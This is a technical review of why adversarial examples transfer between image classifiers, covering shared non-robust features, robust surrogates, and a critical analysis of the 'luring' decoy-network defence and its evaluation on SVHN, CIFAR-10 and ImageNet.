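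Most of the targets' errors were same mistakes, so the rate of same mistakes would rise almost automatically with the rate of all errors. The correlation between the two rates across pairs of models, which was above 0.99, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Same mistakes also became more common as the models became more similar, which is better evidence. Waseda and colleagues measured similarity by how far each picture could move along the surrogate's gradient before each model changed its answer. The average gap between the two distances had a correlation below −0.90 with the rate of same mistakes.

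The experimenters also tested photographs of 100 aircraft variants, where random errors would agree only about 1% of the time. Untargeted attacks still led the models to make many of the same mistakes, perhaps partly because some aircraft look alike and any two models would confuse them. In targeted attacks, the experimenters chose the wrong class at random, and between 6.0% and 9.8% of VGG-16's errors matched those of a ResNet-18 surrogate. This is much lower than for untargeted attacks, but still well above chance.

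Even nearly identical networks sometimes made different mistakes on the same adversarial example. On STL-10, about 20% of targeted single-step examples caused different mistakes in two networks that had the same architecture and initial weights and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a larger perturbation budget caused the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or rose.

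### How shared features lead to different mistakes

Two networks can use the same features but give them different weights. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat adds one unit of a fragile "dog" pattern and one unit of a fragile "frog" pattern, and leaves the logit for "cat" at 1 in both networks. Network A multiplies the dog pattern by 3 and the frog pattern by 2, so it answers "dog". Network B has these weights swapped, so it answers "frog". Doubling the perturbation gives dog and frog logits of 6 and 4 in A, and 4 and 6 in B, so the networks still disagree. This would explain why networks still make different mistakes when the attack has a bigger budget.

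To test the idea, Waseda and colleagues altered pictures to push two networks towards different, randomly chosen classes, by minimising the sum of the two networks' losses. This worked for over 90% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They then trained new classifiers on the altered pictures, labelled with either the first network's target class or the second's. If a picture contains fragile features of both classes, a classifier should learn something about ordinary pictures from either set of labels.

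Each cell below gives two new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The classifiers are a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, except on Fashion-MNIST, where they are a convolutional network and a fully connected network.

| Dataset | Networks attacked | First network's target as label | Second network's target as label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional and fully connected | 82.9%; 62.5% | 80.3%; 75.4% |
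| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 51.3%; 53.9% | 10.2%; 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two ResNet-18s, same initial weights | 50.1%; 54.1% | 59.2%; 58.9% |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 24.0%; 25.4% | 53.7%; 56.0% |
| STL-10 | Two VGG-16s, same initial weights | 38.4%; 51.8% | 52.2%; 52.4% |

Waseda and colleagues count all these scores as better than guessing, but the ResNet-18's 10.2% is no better than chance on a ten-class problem. A new VGG-16 trained on the same pictures and labels reached 71.0%, so the two designs must differ a great deal in which fragile patterns they can pick up. The targets are also random, and the scores of 24.0% and 25.4% are low enough for robust-feature leakage to be a real worry. The scores above 50% are much harder to explain that way.

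The experiment shows that one picture can contain fragile features of two classes and that two networks can respond to them differently. It does not show that this is why networks make different mistakes on ordinary adversarial examples, because the attack deliberately added both sets of features. Waseda and colleagues leave open the possibility that other mechanisms contribute.

They also tried the reverse, making examples that depend only on features many networks use. They attacked a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together and tested the results on a VGG-16. Of 5,000 pictures, 842 caused the same mistake, up from 426 when they attacked the ResNet-18 alone, and 216 caused a different mistake, down from 250. The joint attack fooled the ResNet-18 itself much less often (3,012 pictures instead of 4,586), so different mistakes rose slightly as a share of successful attacks on that network, from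 5.5% to 7.2%. But they fell from 37% to 20% of the VGG-16's errors, so when the joint attack fooled the VGG-16, it was more likely to do so in the intended way.

### Transfer between different kinds of network

Networks with different designs should share fewer features, or at least weight them less similarly. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained a second network to generate perturbations against one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, used it to perturb 9,085 test pictures, and tried those pictures on four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers.

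| Target | Loss of accuracy | Surrogate's errors that the target also got wrong | Of these, different wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18s | 39–56 points | 82–91% | 37–48% |
| Four vision transformers | 25–40 points | 73–81% | 54–57% |

Adversarial examples transferred less well across architectures, but transfer remained strong. The clearest change was in which wrong label the target model gave. Even so, the transformers gave the same wrong label as the surrogate more than 40% of the time, compared with about 11% for random errors.

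The middle column overstates transfer somewhat. The surrogate got 2,336 perturbed pictures wrong, but judging by its accuracy on the unmodified pictures, it would have got about 690 wrong anyway, and pictures that are hard for one network tend to be hard for others. The test also used only one surrogate, a ResNet-18, so it cannot separate the effect of a mismatch in design from the possibility that transformers are harder to fool.

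The surrogate was more resistant to the attack than any target. Its accuracy fell by 18 points, less than half as much as that of any other ResNet-18. It had been used in the adversarial training that produced the perturbations, and this poses a problem for the shared-feature explanation.

### Why do robust surrogates work so well?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that slightly robust surrogates make much better attacks than standard ones. This is surprising because an attack on an adversarially trained network should leave most non-robust features alone, and so should do little to a standard network that depends on them.

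They used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different L2 budgets. They made targeted examples on each model from 1,000 pictures, one per class, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The table shows how often each target gave these examples the label the attacker chose. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and the other targets are ImageNet classifiers.

| Target | Standard surrogate | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
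|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1, a thirtieth of what Ilyas and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet, nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on the vision transformer. For every convolutional target, success peaked at about this budget and then declined, as the original explanation predicts. Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to very robust surrogates ignoring many of the fragile features that standard targets use, so that attacks on these surrogates leave those features unchanged. When the targets were adversarially trained, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

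The rise at small budgets needs another explanation. Springer and colleagues also tried attacks designed to reproduce all the activations that another picture produces in a network's second-to-last layer, instead of targeting a single class. These attacks barely transferred between standard networks but transferred well from slightly robust ones. Standard networks may therefore share fewer fragile features with one another than Ilyas and colleagues assumed.

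### Small patterns inside large ones

The same three researchers had proposed an answer in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. A non-robust feature could respond to an artefact of the dataset that has nothing to do with what a person sees, or to a small part of a pattern that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call the second kind entangled with robust features, which respond to the larger pattern, such as the shape of the whole dog.

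Many small parts of a pattern predict "dog" about equally well, and each standard network may use a different selection of them. A slightly robust network has to respond to more of the pattern, so an attack on it changes more of the parts, including some that any given standard network uses.

The linear formula shows how this could help. Suppose the dog pattern has 100 small parts, and each standard network gives equal weight to 30 of them, chosen at random. Two such networks share about nine parts, so cos θ is about 9/30, or 0.30. A surrogate that gives equal weight to all 100 parts has a cos θ of √(30/100), or 0.55, with every standard network. Its perturbation is spread more thinly but covers every part the target uses. If further robust training made the surrogate drop most of the small parts, the overlap would shrink again.

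*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tests whether entangled features exist by combining two constructions from Ilyas and colleagues. It takes classifiers trained on relabelled adversarial examples and evaluates them on pictures rebuilt from the features of a robust network. If fragile features were unrelated to robust ones, the classifiers should do no better than guessing, and those trained on shifted labels should do worse than guessing.

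With random targets, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored between 21% and 23% on pictures rebuilt with networks of varying robustness. With shifted targets, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, just above the 10% expected from guessing. On nine classes of ImageNet animals, the shifted-target classifier scored higher, at 22% to 24%. The baseline used for comparison there is 11.1%, which assumes that the classes are equally common, but they are not in Restricted ImageNet, the dataset they come from.

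This evidence is fairly thin, and the rebuilt pictures may contain fragile patterns left over from the photographs the procedure started with. But Crawford and colleagues later reached a similar view in a different way, when they found that a network trained on a robust dataset still learns non-robust features.

A more persuasive experiment on transfer measured how well a standard CIFAR-10 classifier recognises test pictures rebuilt from another network's features. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the other network was also standard, 79.9% when that network was trained with an L2 budget of 1/16, and 56.3% when the budget was 1. The classifier therefore had more in common with a slightly robust network than with another standard one. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. They rarely transferred from a standard surrogate and transferred best from one trained with a budget of about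 1/16.

### Robust models against robust models

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 36 ImageNet architectures adversarially, with an L∞ budget of 2/255, and took standard versions from a public collection. For the main test, they attacked four small surrogates of each kind with a budget of 16/255 and tried the examples on eight larger targets of each kind. Without an attack, the standard targets averaged 78.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained ones 64.3%. With the attack, the averages were as follows:

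| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues describe it as a paradox that a defence that protects one model also makes that model more useful for attacking others. Robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of standard targets by only six points more than standard surrogates did, but they lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 points more. The 2017 CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show the same pattern for robust targets.

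Against standard targets, the robust version of a surrogate was the stronger attacker in 27 of the 32 pairs. The standard version was stronger in the other five, three of which paired a small network with a larger one from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201. Close relatives presumably share fragile features that other families do not use. Results for a large standard vision transformer also help answer whether transformers are simply harder to fool, which the single ResNet-18 surrogate left open. A small standard transformer cut the large one's accuracy to 33.9%, while standard convolutional surrogates left it between 43.9% and 60.4%. A match in design therefore matters, and transformers are not simply harder to fool.

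Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain the advantage of robust surrogates. This method estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's output by averaging the gradient over a series of pictures that brighten from black to the original, then multiplying the average by the pixel's value. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied most on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied most on feather texture and patches of background. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes models rely on meaningful features that many models share, so attacks on those features transfer widely.

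That is plausible, but a few attribution maps are weak evidence for it. The maps show which pixels matter in an unmodified picture, not which features the attack changes, and Awad and colleagues do not measure whether surrogates with more object-like maps transfer better. The attack itself follows integrated gradients, so it may work especially well with models that have clean maps. The robust models also all came from the same few training recipes, while the standard ones came ready-made, and that difference alone could make the robust models more alike.

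I think the budgets matter more than the maps. At 16/255, the attack was eight times as large as the changes the robust models had trained on. Under a direct 20-step PGD attack at 5/255, none of the 36 kept more than 13% accuracy. Most of what these models had learned was therefore no longer robust at 16/255, so it is not very surprising that examples of that size made on one fool another. A perturbation of the same size from a standard surrogate can do them less harm, because much of it goes into finer patterns that they ignore.

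### Smoothness, and what remains of the explanation

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) analyses transfer through two properties rather than features. They are the surrogate's smoothness (how slowly its gradient changes as the image changes) and the similarity between its gradients and the target's. On a rough surrogate, an attack with many steps can end in a narrow pit that no other network has, like the bugs studied by Crawford and colleagues. If a little adversarial training smooths the surrogate, but a lot turns its gradients away from those of a standard target, transfer would first rise and then fall.

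Gradient similarity and shared features are compatible explanations, because using the same features is one reason for two models to have similar gradients. In the linear case, gradient similarity is cos θ. Smoothness is a separate factor, because two surrogates could use the same features and still differ in how smooth they are. The experiments with robust surrogates change both the features and the smoothness, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement comes from entangled features and how much from a smoother surrogate.

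The shared-feature explanation still holds for standard networks, but it needs amending for robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that transfer can arise from non-robust features. Their explanation would fail if it required robust and non-robust features to be two separate sets, with only the non-robust set causing transfer. But they defined robustness relative to a perturbation budget, so a feature can be robust at one budget and non-robust at a larger one. Their control experiment fits this definition: they attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with the same L2 budget used to train it, 0.5, and a new network learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, the CIFAR-10 surrogates that transferred best were trained with a budget of 1/16 and attacked with a budget of 2, which is 32 times as large.

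## How does an added decoy network mislead an attacker?

If attacks transfer because two models respond to the same fragile patterns, a defender could let attackers work on a model that responds to different ones. Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre (2020), in *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, try to build such a model by placing an extra network, the decoy network P, in front of a finished classifier, the target model M. The attacker can query only the combination of the two, the augmented model T:

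$$T(x) = M(P(x))$$

P takes a picture and returns another of the same size, which M then classifies. The defender keeps M private and can remove P at any time. An attacker who makes an adversarial example on T has worked on the wrong model, and the defender hopes the example will fail when M receives it without P. The slides for the conference version, *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), describe this as fooling the attacker rather than preventing the attack.

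The method suits a classifier that is already in use, because M does not change and training P requires pictures but no labels. A defender can also combine it with other defences, such as adversarial training of M.

### Same answers, different weaknesses

P has two purposes. The first is prediction neutrality, which means that T should give an ordinary picture x the same label as M does. The second is adversarial luring, which means that if an altered picture x′ fools T, M should give x′ a different label from T's, ideally the correct one.

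If P returned every picture unchanged, T would be neutral, but every attack on T would also work on M. P can achieve both neutrality on ordinary pictures and luring on altered ones because it can treat the two kinds differently.

As a toy example, suppose a picture consists of two numbers. In ordinary pictures, both are 1 for a cat and −1 for a ship. M uses only the first number and outputs "cat" if it is positive. P swaps the two numbers. This leaves ordinary pictures unchanged, so T and M agree on all of them, but T depends on the second number. The smallest change to the cat (1, 1) that makes T output "ship" lowers the second number to just below 0. M still outputs "cat" because the first number is still 1.

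### What the attacker reverses

Bernhard and colleagues explain luring with the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. If f is a useful feature of M, the corresponding feature of T is f(P(x)), which is f applied to the picture that P returns. An attacker who exploits a non-robust feature of T has found a small change to x that reverses f(P(x)). The effect on M depends on f(x), and two cases favour the defender.

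- The feature f is robust in M. The fragility then comes from P, and the attacker's change leaves f still pointing to the correct class when M receives the picture directly.
- The feature f is non-robust in M too, so some small change would reverse it, but the attacker has found a change that reverses f(P(x)) instead. That change may push f(x) towards another class, so M and T give different labels.

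The defence fails if the same change reverses f both with and without P.

The chain rule gives the direction that the attacker follows:

$$\nabla_x\, f(P(x)) = J_P(x)^\top\, \nabla f(P(x))$$

J_P is the Jacobian of P, a table of how strongly each number in P's output responds to each number in its input. If P copied its input, J_P would be the identity matrix and the attacker would follow M's gradient. In the toy case, M's gradient is (1, 0) and the swap turns it into (0, 1), at right angles to the direction that would fool M. Neutrality puts few limits on J_P in directions along which ordinary pictures never vary, so P can redirect the attacker's gradient without changing T's answers on ordinary pictures.

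### The luring loss

Many networks P would be neutral, but most would probably do little to mislead an attacker. Bernhard and colleagues look for a useful one by controlling the order of T's logits, without using adversarial examples in training.

For a picture x, let α be the class that M predicts and β the class to which M gives its second-highest logit. Write h_i for T's logit for class i. The loss is

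$$L(x, M) = -\lambda\,(h_\alpha - h_\beta) + \max(0,\; h_c - h_\alpha)$$

The first term falls as T's logit for M's predicted class rises above T's logit for M's runner-up class. The second term penalises T when its logit for some other class, c, is higher than its logit for α. The positive number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

Suppose λ = 1 and M gives a picture of a cat the logits 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". Then α is "cat" and β is "dog". T might change as follows during training:

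| Model | Cat | Dog | Truck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| T, early | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| T, later | 4 | −2 | 3 | −6 |

The loss falls from −(3 − 2.5) = −0.5 to −(4 + 2) = −6. The second term is zero both times because "cat" has T's highest logit. M assigns probabilities of 73% to "cat", 27% to "dog" and under 1% to "truck". The later T also assigns 73% to "cat", but 27% to "truck" and under 1% to "dog".

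An attacker who accepts any wrong label will now probably change the label from "cat" to "truck", since "truck" scores only 1 below "cat" in T, compared with 5 below in M. If the attack raised the score for "truck" relative to "cat" by 2 in both models, and barely changed the score for "dog", it would change T's answer to "truck" but not M's.

The loss does not guarantee this outcome. It would also be −6 if T's logits were 4, −2 and −10, but "dog" would still be the nearest rival. The loss pushes the runner-up's logit down, and another class becomes the nearest rival only if its own logit stays high enough. With two classes, there is no other rival and the loss merely rewards confidence, so the argument about the order of logits needs at least three.

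M's parameters are fixed, so T can produce the logits 4, −2 and 3 only if P turns the cat into a picture for which M outputs those logits. Fixing M also limits how far the loss can fall. The first term has no lower bound by itself, but P has to return a valid picture, and the gap between two of M's logits is bounded on valid pictures.

### Keeping T's answers correct

The first term compares only two classes, so it cannot stop a third from having the highest logit. Suppose T gives "cat" 2, "dog" −8 and "truck" 4. The first term is −10 at λ = 1. T's answer is now "truck", which is wrong, so the second term adds a penalty of 2. The total is −8, which is still lower than the −6 for the correct answer in the table. At λ = 0.1, the totals are +1 for the wrong answer and −0.6 for the correct one. A large λ can therefore reduce ordinary accuracy, while a small one does less to encourage a change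 in the order of the logits.

These calculations take c to be the highest-scoring class other than α. In both the 2020 paper and the slides, Bernhard and colleagues instead define c as the class with T's second-highest logit. Read literally, their definition removes the penalty in the example above. "Cat" has T's second-highest logit there, so c and α are the same class and the second term is 2 − 2 = 0. At λ = 0.1 the loss would be −1, lower than the −0.6 for the correct answer, so training would favour the mistake.

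On the literal reading, the second term is positive only when M's class, α, comes third or lower in T. The two readings agree whenever T and M predict the same class, because T's runner-up is then the strongest class other than α. They differ only when T and M disagree, which is when the term is needed. The slides describe the term as compulsory for prediction neutrality, so the literal definition is probably worded incorrectly. The published definition does not make clear which version the experiments used, and anyone reimplementing the method should exclude α explicitly.

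### Training the decoy

Training repeats four steps, with M's parameters frozen throughout:

1. Pass a batch of unlabelled pictures through M and record α and β for each one.
2. Pass the same pictures through P and then M to get T's logits, and find c.
3. Average the loss over the batch and compute its gradient with respect to P's parameters, working backwards through M.
4. Change P's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

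Training uses M's predictions instead of labels, so P learns to preserve those predictions, including the wrong ones. The gradient has to pass through M, so training P this way requires access to M's parameters, or at least to its gradients. It takes much less computation than adversarial training with PGD because no step includes an attack.

### Three controls

Any network placed in front of M changes the gradients an attacker follows. Attacks on T might therefore fail on M simply because T has extra layers. To separate the effect of the luring loss from such causes, Bernhard and colleagues trained three other augmented models.

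*Stack* has the same structure as T, but both of its parts, P and M, were retrained together using ordinary cross-entropy. It measures how well attacks transfer to the original M from a deeper network trained for the same task.

In *Auto*, P is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It was trained separately from M, using a binary cross-entropy loss on the pictures. *Auto* is a control for the case where P's output is close to a plain copy of its input.

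*C_E*, the most informative control, trains P with the cross-entropy between T's probabilities and M's, so that T imitates M's decisions. For the cat in the example, this loss would push T's probability for "dog" towards M's 27%, whereas the luring loss pushes it towards zero. Both methods are meant to achieve neutrality, but only the luring loss is designed to change the order of the other classes.

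A second difference between C_E and the luring model is that the luring loss always rewards a wider gap between α and β, while the C_E loss rewards T for matching M's confidence. A fourth control could have widened the gap between α and whichever other class T scored highest, regardless of M's runner-up. This would have shown whether the order of the classes matters or whether large gaps are enough.

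### Disagreement and inefficiency

Bernhard and colleagues compared the four models on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 using two rates, both measured on the adversarial examples that fool T. The disagreement rate is the share of these examples that M and T label differently. The inefficient adversarial examples rate is the share that M classifies correctly. Since T is wrong on all these examples, M disagrees with T whenever M is right, so the disagreement rate is always at least as high as the inefficient adversarial examples rate.

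Their SVHN evaluation makes it possible to work out both rates for one demanding case. They attacked each augmented model with several gradient-based methods tuned for transfer, and reported the best results for the attacker. At a budget of 0.08, about 20 steps out of 255, the accuracy of all four augmented models was zero, so every example counts as successful. They also report how often M was correct, and how often M was either correct or in disagreement with T. Subtraction gives the rest:

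| Augmented model | M correct | M wrong, with a different label from T | M gives T's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| Auto | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| C_E | 6% | 7% | 87% |
| Luring | 48% | 19% | 33% |

The inefficiency rate is the first column of figures, and the disagreement rate is the sum of the first two. It is 67% for the luring model and 13% for C_E. (The split is approximate if different attacks supplied the best figures for the two measures.)

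Extra layers and neutrality do not explain the effect, since the controls have both and nearly all attacks on them transfer. The luring loss also changes the mistakes that M still makes. When M was wrong, its label differed from T's in 37% of cases with the luring model and 7% with C_E.

The rates measure how M responds to an attack and cannot identify the kind of feature involved, so the two middle columns cannot be matched to the two favourable cases. A correct answer from M does not necessarily indicate a robust feature, and a different wrong answer does not necessarily indicate a non-robust one. In the toy case with the swapped numbers, M's answer stays correct although its feature is exactly as fragile as T's.

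### Is T simply easier to fool?

The decoy P could also protect M trivially, by making T so fragile that an attacker might stop after a change too small to affect M. To check for this, Bernhard and colleagues measured the distortion, the size of the changes that the attacks made. On MNIST they used the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels.

The SVHN results also count against this explanation. The luring model was slightly harder to fool than the controls, keeping 11% accuracy under transfer-tuned attacks at a budget of 0.03, while the controls kept between 1% and 4%.

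SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from T's logits, gives the opposite ranking. At the same budget, it reduced the luring model's accuracy to zero, while the controls kept 6% to 10%. The estimated gradient therefore worked better than the exact one on the luring model but worse on every control. Researchers usually treat better results from an estimated gradient as a warning of gradient masking, in which a model's exact gradient is a poor guide to the changes that would fool it. The evidence here is slight, because tuning an attack for transfer can weaken it against the model it is made on, but it raises the possibility that part of the luring effect comes from irregular gradients in P.

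### Different features or only different gradients?

Bernhard and colleagues want M and T to "rely on different concepts" when they classify a picture. The swapped numbers are an example, because each number predicts the class on its own and the two models use different ones. At least two other mechanisms could produce high disagreement and inefficiency rates.

P might give T a weakness that has nothing to do with the classes. Keep the two-number pictures and the same M, but let P add ten times the difference between the numbers to the first one:

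$$P(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + 10(x_2 - x_1),\; x_2)$$

The difference is zero in every ordinary picture, so P is again neutral. But T's answer now depends on the sign of 10x₂ − 9x₁. Changing the cat from (1, 1) to about (1.05, 0.94) fools T, while M becomes slightly more confident in "cat". This is the contamination that Goh described, because 10x₂ − 9x₁ counts as a useful, non-robust feature of T even though its fragility comes from a bug in P.

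Alternatively, T and M might use the same features in the same way and differ only in which class is the nearest rival. Suppose that M's logits are weighted sums of the pixels and that P adds one fixed, faint pattern to every picture of a cat. The pattern could lower "dog" and raise "truck", as in the worked example. For small changes to the picture, every logit would have the same gradient in T as in M. The attack would still tend to fail on M, because it would aim at "truck", which M ranks far behind "cat".

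*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* compares logit gradients, which helps rule out this last possibility. If the gradient of the same class's logit differs between T and M, P has done more than change the nearest rival. A second test would fix the attacker's target class in advance, so that the attacks on both models aim for the same label. But neither test can distinguish the swapped numbers from the bug in P, because the gradients of T and M differ in both toy cases, by 90 degrees in the first and about 132 degrees in the second.

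For MNIST, Bernhard and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which use the gradient to show which pixels have the most influence. They drew one for the classification loss and one for the output of P in each of three augmented models, and they discuss the influence of background pixels, the black area around the digit. That influence could support either interpretation, depending on where the pixels are. A black pixel in the middle of a zero is informative because ink there might indicate an eight. But a corner pixel is black in almost every scan, so a strong response to it doesn't reflect anything the model has learned about digits.

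A better test would be to repeat the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, building a shifted-target dataset from attacks on T and checking whether a new network trained on it learns anything about ordinary pictures. It would also help to train several decoys for the same M from different starting points, because examples that exploit a quirk of one decoy should fail on the others, as Nakkiran's bugs failed on retrained networks.

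The checks that Bernhard and colleagues report therefore support a narrower claim than their explanation. The luring loss makes T far more vulnerable than the controls do to changes that often leave M unaffected. The checks do not establish whether those changes exploit patterns that predict the label.

The separation is also far from complete. On SVHN, at a budget of 0.08, M classified 94% of the SPSA examples correctly, but only 48% of those from the transfer-tuned attacks. If T and M relied on entirely different features, a better attack on T should have reduced M's accuracy much less. Attacks tuned for transfer often average the gradient over shifted or resized copies of an image, which would tend to cancel any weakness of P that depends on exact pixel values. The fragile patterns that M and T still share would survive the averaging.

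## How well does the decoy network protect the hidden model?

The luring defence assumes an attacker who can send pictures to the augmented model T, read its logits, and change each picture by up to ε in the L∞ norm. The attacker can't see T's parameters or query the target model M without its decoy. Any protection therefore has to come from the difference between fooling T and fooling M.

### Two uses for one decoy

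In the first use, the defender runs both M and T on every picture. If their labels match, the system returns that label. If the labels differ, the system treats the picture as an attack and returns no label. To get a wrong label, an attacker needs a picture that M and T mislabel in the same way.

In the second use, the public can query only T, and M runs somewhere else. For example, a company might offer T as an online service and install M in cameras whose outputs outsiders cannot see. An attacker could use the online service to prepare an adversarial picture and then show it to a camera, and the defender hopes that the camera will still classify it correctly. The online service itself gets no protection. In tests by Bernhard and colleagues, the strongest attacks reduced T's accuracy to zero on SVHN at ε = 0.06 and on ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

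Each use has its own measure. When M runs elsewhere, the relevant measure is adversarial accuracy, the share of altered pictures that M classifies correctly without the decoy. Detection adversarial accuracy also counts pictures that M gets wrong but T labels differently, because the system would refuse to answer them. Subtracting detection adversarial accuracy from 100% gives the share of attacks that produce a wrong answer without raising an alarm. This second measure counts every refusal as a success for the defender, however much it inconveniences the user.

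### The attacks

*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* tests 1,000 pictures that were classified correctly before the attack, so every accuracy under attack starts from 100%. The attacks were of three kinds:

- SPSA estimates the gradient from T's logits.
- ECO also uses T's scores, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. It searches among perturbations that move whole blocks of pixels up or down by the full ε.
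- MIM-W is the label for the best result from several attacks tuned for transfer. They use T's exact gradient.

The name MIM-W refers to the momentum iterative method, which changes PGD by keeping a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The number μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that change sign tend to cancel, so the attack depends less on small irregularities in one model's gradient.

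An attacker who has only T's logits could not run MIM-W. Bernhard and colleagues include it as a stricter test, anticipating better gradient-free attacks. This was sensible, because the defence would have looked much better if tested with SPSA alone.

### Results from 2020

The table gives the results for MIM-W. Where there are two figures, the first is M's accuracy and the second is the detection accuracy. Stack and C_E are controls. In Stack, the decoy and the classifier were retrained together, and in C_E, the decoy learned only to imitate M's probabilities.

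| Dataset and budget | Stack | C_E | Luring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 | 32%; 35% | 41%; 45% | 81%; 87% |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 6%; 9% | 10%; 18% | 58%; 71% |
| SVHN, 0.08 | 3%; 6% | 6%; 13% | 48%; 67% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 24% | 15% | 30% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | – | 23%; 35% | 40%; 55% |
| ImageNet, 5/255 | – | 15%; 25% | 28%; 43% |
| ImageNet, 6/255 | – | 8%; 18% | 18%; 33% |

On SVHN the effect is large at every budget. The weaker attacks hardly affect M at all. At 0.08, M keeps 84% accuracy under ECO, compared with 29% for C_E and 3% for Stack. (ECO failed to fool T on 9% of those pictures, so the 84% slightly flatters the defence.)

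The CIFAR-10 results are much less encouraging. At a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, M keeps 30% accuracy, only six points more than with Stack. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so the gain probably isn't due to the choice of test pictures. But six points is a small gain for a specially designed loss, and retraining the decoy from another starting point could change the figure. The gain over C_E is 15 points, which suggests that the luring loss has an effect beyond imitation.

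For ImageNet, C_E is the only one of the two controls reported. C_E left M more accurate than Stack did on SVHN, but less accurate on CIFAR-10. If ImageNet resembles CIFAR-10 in this respect, the 17-point gain at 4/255 would be smaller against Stack. The gain shrinks to 10 points at 6/255, where 67% of attacks get a wrong answer past the detector, compared with 82% for C_E.

### What the decoy costs

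The defender never changes M, so M keeps its ordinary accuracy, but users of T get less accurate predictions. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy is 89.3% for M and 85.3% for T, so T makes over a third more errors. On ImageNet, it is 71.3% for M and 65.3% for T.

A defender who runs both models and refuses to answer whenever they disagree will also refuse some ordinary pictures. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* gives no false-alarm rate, but its figures for unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures imply that M and T disagree on at least 10% of them. The pictures the system accepted would probably be the easier ones, so its answers should be right more often than M's are on the whole test set.

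A false-alarm rate of 10% would also make the alarm hard to use. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures are attacks and the system catches all of them. It would also flag about 990 ordinary pictures, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. A defender could record the disagreement and return M's label instead of refusing, but then the attacker would have direct access to M's answers.

### Adding adversarial training

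When Bernhard and colleagues combined the decoy with an adversarially trained M on CIFAR-10, M kept 85% accuracy under attack. That figure covers only pictures M classified correctly before the attack, which is why it is higher than M's accuracy on ordinary pictures, about 79%. As a share of all test pictures, it would be roughly 67%.

Adversarial training might explain nearly all of the combination's gain from 30% to 85%. Adversarially trained models are hard to fool with transferred examples even without a decoy. In the 2017 tests by Mądry and colleagues, their resistant CIFAR-10 network kept about 99% of its ordinary accuracy against examples from a standard copy and 74% against examples from a resistant copy. The combination's 85% lies between these two. Attacks have improved since then, but Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *RobustBlack* that advanced black-box attacks still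 have limited success against even simple adversarially trained models.

Measuring what luring contributes would require Stack and C_E decoys for the same adversarially trained M, and the published comparison has neither. If attacks on a C_E decoy also left M at around 85%, the luring loss would add nothing.

Awad and colleagues found that attacks built on robust surrogates were by far the most damaging to robust targets. They warn of an "ecosystem-level risk", in which strengthening one model gives attackers a better tool against others. An attacker who suspected that M was adversarially trained would therefore do better with a robust surrogate than with a standard one, and could prepare the attack without sending T any pictures.

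### What if the attacker knows about the decoy?

Bernhard and colleagues claim that an attacker gains nothing from knowing about the decoy. The claim depends on M staying hidden and on outsiders being unable to query it. Even then, it seems to hold only for an attacker who uses only T to make the adversarial examples.

An attacker with white-box access to T could defeat the defence immediately, because T consists of P followed by M. P returns a picture of the same size as its input, so the boundary between the two networks should be easy to find. The attacker could then remove P and attack M directly. To defeat the detector as well, the attacker could minimise the sum of M's and T's losses for the same wrong label.

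The two-number example from the previous section shows that fooling both models need not take a larger budget. In that example, M uses only the first number and T only the second. Moving a cat picture from (1, 1) to about (1, −0.01) fools only T, so the detector catches it. Moving it to about (−0.01, −0.01) fools both models, and the L∞ size of the move is the same because that norm counts only the largest change to any one number.

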